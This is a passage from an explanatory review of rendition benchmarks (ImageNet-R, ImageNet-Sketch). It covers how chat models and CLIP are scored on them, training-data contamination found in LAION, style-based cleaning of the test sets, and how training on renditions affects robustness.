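GPT-4o's accuracy did depend on which photographs were sent together. When all ten photographs in a request belonged to the same class, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, and Qwen3-VL's rose from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give every picture in a request the same label. It is easy to group images this way by mistake with ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, because both store each class in its own folder. A script that reads the files in order and sends them in tens will group them by class unless it shuffles them first.

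Kisel and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet photographs and allowed several right answers where a picture shows several objects. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points for GPT-4o and 3.0 for the largest SigLIP 2, but fell by 0.1 for EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The original labels therefore understate how well name-based models recognise photographs, which makes these models' drop in accuracy on renditions look slightly smaller than it is.

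### Chat models on the two rendition sets

Kisel and colleagues used only photographs, and there doesn't seem to be a similar comparison of scoring methods on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. A fairly close test, in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout a list of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 6,874 illusion images. Each model had one attempt per image and was instructed to reply with one class name, guessing if unsure.

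Off-list answers would probably be more common on renditions. In Kisel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave them for 5.3% of all the photographs but for 16.4% of those that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. A tattoo of a goldfish does show a goldfish, but "tattoo" also describes the picture fairly and isn't on the list. The Snoopy pen shows the same problem in reverse, because ImageNet labels that photograph by the object, while ImageNet-R would label a drawing of Snoopy by its subject, if at all. A prompt for a rendition test therefore has to specify that the answer should name the thing depicted.

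Unlike CLIP, a chat model takes the whole list of class names as input, so cutting the list from 1,000 names to 200 might change its choice even between two names that are on both lists. The proof that masking can't lower a score therefore doesn't apply. A shorter list will usually help, but measuring by how much would require running both versions.

Volkov and colleagues ran a newer chat model, GPT-5.4, on ImageNet-Sketch as part of their search for wrong labels. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer on 33,120 of the 50,889 sketches, and 86.6% of those answers matched the label. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the full set, measured against the dataset's own labels, was therefore at least about 56.4%.

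GPT-5.4's accuracy also has an upper limit if SigLIP2-g scored about 77.4% in this comparison, as it did in *Perception Encoder*. SigLIP2-g would then have been right on about 10,700 of the 17,769 sketches where the two models disagreed. GPT-5.4 would have been wrong on all of those, so it would have scored at most 70.3%. It probably trails the best image encoders on this set by at least seven points, though some of that gap could come from how its written answers were matched to the labels.

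## 2023 to 2025: Checks on what the images show

A score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch measures robustness to renditions only if the test images are renditions and the model saw few renditions in training. Neither condition fully holds. Training on Instagram images cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. (Hendrycks and colleagues give the gain as 37.5%, but the two errors differ by 33.3 points.) They had already warned that, without examining the Instagram images, they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network at all.

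### Removing close matches from the training data

Researchers can examine this kind of training data in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 1,553 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) and 297 in ImageNet-R (1.0%). ImageNet's training photographs contain near-duplicates of only 18 images in ImageNet-Sketch and 104 in ImageNet-R.

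The researchers measured the similarity of two images by comparing their CLIP embeddings, with 1 as the highest possible value. 98% of ImageNet-Sketch images and 88% of ImageNet-R images had a closer match in LAION-400M than among ImageNet's training photographs. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with closer matches. It classified 35% correctly when the closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was near 1. This doesn't prove that the matches caused the higher accuracy, because a typical, popular drawing of a lighthouse is likely to have copies online and is also easy to recognise.

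The researchers therefore removed the matches and trained CLIP again. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between test image t and web image x, and let m(t) be the similarity between t and its closest ImageNet training photograph. They deleted every web image x for which

s(t, x) > m(t)

for any test image t. The remaining web images are no closer to the test images than ImageNet's own photographs are. The full training set in the table has 200 million web images, already without duplicates of one another, plus ImageNet's training photographs.

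| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | – | 72.90% | 50.21% |
| No close matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 69.48% | 46.92% |
| No close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 69.35% | 44.78% |
| No close matches to six ImageNet test sets | 12.4 million | 67.88% | 44.12% |

When CLIP was trained without close matches to the sketches, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 5.4 points to 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

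Deleting training images that matched ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R slightly more than deleting those that matched ImageNet-R itself. This is probably partly because up to a third of ImageNet-R's images come from ImageNet-Sketch, and partly because the ImageNet-Sketch deletion removed 2.6 million more images than the ImageNet-R one.

This method removes individual images rather than a whole style. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the researchers deleted very similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of many other things stayed in the training data. They acknowledged this and did not claim to have measured how CLIP would handle a style it had never seen. Measuring that would require a program that could find every rendition, and they doubted that anyone could clearly define what counts as one. For example, it is unclear whether a tattoo or a small sketch on an object in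 a photograph would count.

### Sorting images by style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues, joined by two other researchers, later built such a program. In their second study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they asked how much CLIP's accuracy depends on training with renditions of any kind. They looked for images of the wrong kind, which they call "domain contamination", in both the training data and the test sets.

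The images were sorted mainly by texture. Photographs and detailed computer renders that preserve fine texture count as natural. Pictures with flat or simplified textures count as renditions. The ambiguous category includes tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back, and sculptures with real objects around them.

The researchers labelled 1,000 images from each test set by hand.

| | Renditions | Natural | Ambiguous |
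|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 859 | 22 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 937 | 49 | 14 |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 16 | 934 | 50 |

ImageNet-Sketch has more than twice ImageNet-R's share of natural images. This fits how the sets were made, since the search filter Wang and colleagues used for ImageNet-Sketch let black-and-white photographs through, while ImageNet-R had two rounds of human checks. Scaling up from the samples gives estimates of about 660 natural images in ImageNet-R and 2,500 in ImageNet-Sketch. With 1,000 labels per set, the 95% confidence intervals for the shares are 1.5% to 3.3% for ImageNet-R and 3.7% to 6.4% for ImageNet-Sketch.

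The labelling procedure may have made these shares too low. A rough classifier first gave every image a provisional label, and a person then checked the labels in batches of 25. The classifier had been trained on the test sets themselves, with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as its examples of renditions, so it would tend to label a stray photograph in either set "rendition". That label would stay if the person overlooked it. The annotator checked 750 to 1,000 web images an hour, or about four seconds per image. Two more people later relabelled 3,000 of those web images, and the majority label agreed with the original 93% of the time.

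The texture rule also means that a "natural" image in ImageNet-R wasn't necessarily included by mistake. A sharp photograph of a plush panda could count as natural because it shows real fabric in fine detail, but ImageNet-R was meant to include such images. The same is true of some other toys, sculptures and images from video games. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted textures unlike those in ImageNet's photographs, and plush is unlike a panda's fur. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked instead whether an image has fine texture at all. This difference probably explains why ImageNet-R has over eight times as many ambiguous images as ImageNet-Sketch.

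### The automatic count is higher for ImageNet-R

The researchers trained two style classifiers, both built on a large CLIP model, to sort whole data sets. One detects natural images and the other detects renditions, and an image counts as ambiguous if they disagree. At their default settings, the classifiers label 9.75% of ImageNet-R as natural, more than four times the hand-labelled share of 2.2%. They label 3.69% of ImageNet-Sketch as natural, which is below the hand-labelled share of 4.9%.

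The researchers also used stricter settings, at which 98% of the images each classifier selected from a validation set were correct. That set had equal numbers of natural images, renditions and ambiguous images. Natural images are much rarer in ImageNet-R, so a larger share of the images labeled natural there are mislabeled. Even at the strict settings, the natural-image classifier labels 3.56% of ImageNet-R as natural. If the true share is 2.2%, at least 38% of those labels are wrong. The errors probably include toys and sculptures with realistic textures.

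The hand-labelled share is therefore the better estimate for ImageNet-R, and the choice matters for ResNet-50. Suppose that a share p of ImageNet-R consists of ordinary photographs, and that ResNet-50 gets 92.1% of them right, as it does on ImageNet-200. Its accuracy on the other images is then

(36.1% − p × 92.1%) / (1 − p)

If 2.2% of the images are photographs, accuracy on the rest is 34.8%, so the photographs add 1.3 points to the published score. If 9.75% are photographs, accuracy on the rest is about 30%, and the photographs add six points. The same calculation for ImageNet-Sketch, with 4.9% photographs, gives 2.7 points. That is probably too high, because most of those photographs are black and white and may be harder to classify than ordinary ones.

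Stray photographs raise CLIP's score much less than ResNet-50's. CLIP scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R and probably about 92% on photographs of the same classes, so even if 9.75% of ImageNet-R were photographs, they would add only about 0.3 points to its score. The photographs therefore make ResNet-50 look slightly closer to CLIP than it is.

### The cleaned test sets remove many real renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues made cleaned versions of the test sets by keeping only the images that the strict classifier identified as renditions. This left 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images and 34,564 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889.

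Most of the discarded images were probably renditions too. When the researchers compared the strict classifier with their hand labels, it found only 60% of the renditions in ImageNet-R and 71% of those in ImageNet-Sketch. Nearly everything it did accept was a rendition, so the hand labels give a rough idea of what it removed:

| Removed images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Renditions | about 9,900 | about 13,100 |
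| Ambiguous | about 3,600 | about 700 |
| Natural | about 700 | about 2,500 |
| Total | 14,153 | 16,325 |

For every natural image removed from ImageNet-R, the filter also removed about 14 renditions.

The filter keeps the images that the classifier rates least like photographs, so it is more likely to remove a realistic oil painting of a lion than a flat cartoon of one. This probably makes the test harder for a network trained only on photographs. Because the filter is built on CLIP, it may also favour drawings that CLIP-like models recognise easily.

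Cleaning also changes the balance of classes. ImageNet-R keeps all 200 classes, but its average falls from 150 images per class to 79, and subjects that are popular as toys may lose more. ImageNet-Sketch loses nine classes, leaving 991, and its average falls from about 50 images per class to 35. Classes that are mostly texture, such as velvet, may have lost the most images. Anyone scoring a model on the cleaned ImageNet-Sketch also has to decide whether to mask the nine missing classes.

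A more lenient filter would remove only the images that the strict classifier labels as natural. This would remove 3.56% of ImageNet-R, probably including some legitimate images of toys, but only 1.21% of ImageNet-Sketch, leaving most of its photographs in. Checking all 80,889 images by hand would work better, and would take one person roughly 80 to 110 hours at the speed of the web-image annotator.

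### How much the training data matters

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used their style classifiers to pick out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION. They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of the two, each containing 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy over seven rendition test sets: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the five DomainNet styles other than photographs.

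| Training images | Original test sets | Cleaned test sets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 21.98% | 17.81% | −4.17 |
| Random web images | 40.66% | 39.58% | −1.08 |
| Natural images with 13 million renditions | 40.48% | 40.78% | +0.30 |
| Natural images with 16 million renditions | 41.46% | 42.07% | +0.61 |

The model trained only on natural images loses the most accuracy when the test sets are cleaned, so stray photographs had raised its score more than the other models' scores. The two models whose training data includes many renditions score slightly higher on the cleaned sets.

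Stray photographs probably don't account for the whole 4.17-point drop. By the hand labels, natural images make up 5.4% of the seven test sets on average. Even if the natural-only model got 60% of those right, well above its 37% average on five sets of photographs, removing them would lower its score by only about 2.2 points. The rest of the drop would come from removing ambiguous images and realistic renditions.

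The drop is also probably smaller on the two ImageNet sets than on average, because DomainNet's infographics and paintings are much more contaminated. Natural images make up 13.4% of the infographics and 10.1% of the paintings, compared with 2.2% of ImageNet-R and 4.9% of ImageNet-Sketch.

Renditions in the training data have a far larger effect than photographs in the test sets. The model trained on random web images leads the natural-only model by 18.7 points on the original test sets and by 21.8 on the cleaned sets, so cleaning changes the gap by only about three points.

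The two models score almost the same on photographs (36.9% and 37.6%), so the natural-only model isn't worse in general. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is much closer to that of ImageNet-trained networks than to that of ordinary CLIP models. The pattern held across training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the natural-only models were about 40% as accurate as models trained on the same number of random web images.

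The researchers didn't control which objects appeared in each training set, so filtering out renditions may also have removed subjects that people draw more often than they photograph. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore be due to missing subjects rather than the missing style. The nearly equal scores on photographs suggest that this isn't the main cause.

Renditions also make up between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training images, by the automatic count. To test whether these help, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained some ResNet-50 models on ImageNet images that their classifier labeled natural, and others on the same number of random ImageNet images. The two groups performed about the same on the rendition sets, so ResNet-50's 36% accuracy on ImageNet-R doesn't seem to depend on the renditions in its training data.

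### Seeing other sketches helps

Deleting close matches in the 2023 study lowered CLIP's accuracy by only a few points, but training without any clear renditions roughly halved it. These results are compatible because the 2023 study left most of the renditions in place. By the strict count, renditions made up 7.9% of the web images before the deletions and 6.4% of the training data after them. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from the millions that remained.

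In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on DomainNet sketches from a fixed group of classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
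| The same, plus sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles and on sketches of unrelated objects raised accuracy by 17.4 points, out of a possible 24.8, without any sketches of the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same ability to generalize could explain why CLIP did so well in the 2023 study, where sketches of other objects also remained in the training data. The training sets in Kempf and colleagues' experiments had at most about 10 million images, so the proportions may differ for a model trained on LAION.

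Accuracy also depends on which sketches are added to the training data. When the extra sketches came from other DomainNet classes, which were possible answers in the test, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. A model trained this way may learn to assign every sketch to one of the classes that had sketches in training, even when the sketch shows something else.

CLIP's high scores on renditions therefore reflect some real ability to connect a familiar object with a familiar style, but they are weak evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar style. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that current tests may overestimate CLIP's robustness to kinds of image absent from its training data.

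Many papers still treat the two test sets as unlike CLIP's training data. *SCAP* (2025) states that ImageNet-Sketch differs greatly from that data because it contains only black-and-white sketches, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses both sets as out-of-distribution tests. OpenAI hasn't released the original CLIP's training images, so nobody outside the company can count the sketches in them. But LAION, a similar collection of web images, contains millions of renditions.

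Tests of blurred and compressed photographs have the same problem, because the web is full of such images. So in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six new distortions that even web-scale training data should lack. This is harder to do for renditions, because almost any style that people draw in is already online. To test a model on an unfamiliar drawing style, researchers will usually have to keep that style out of its training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did.
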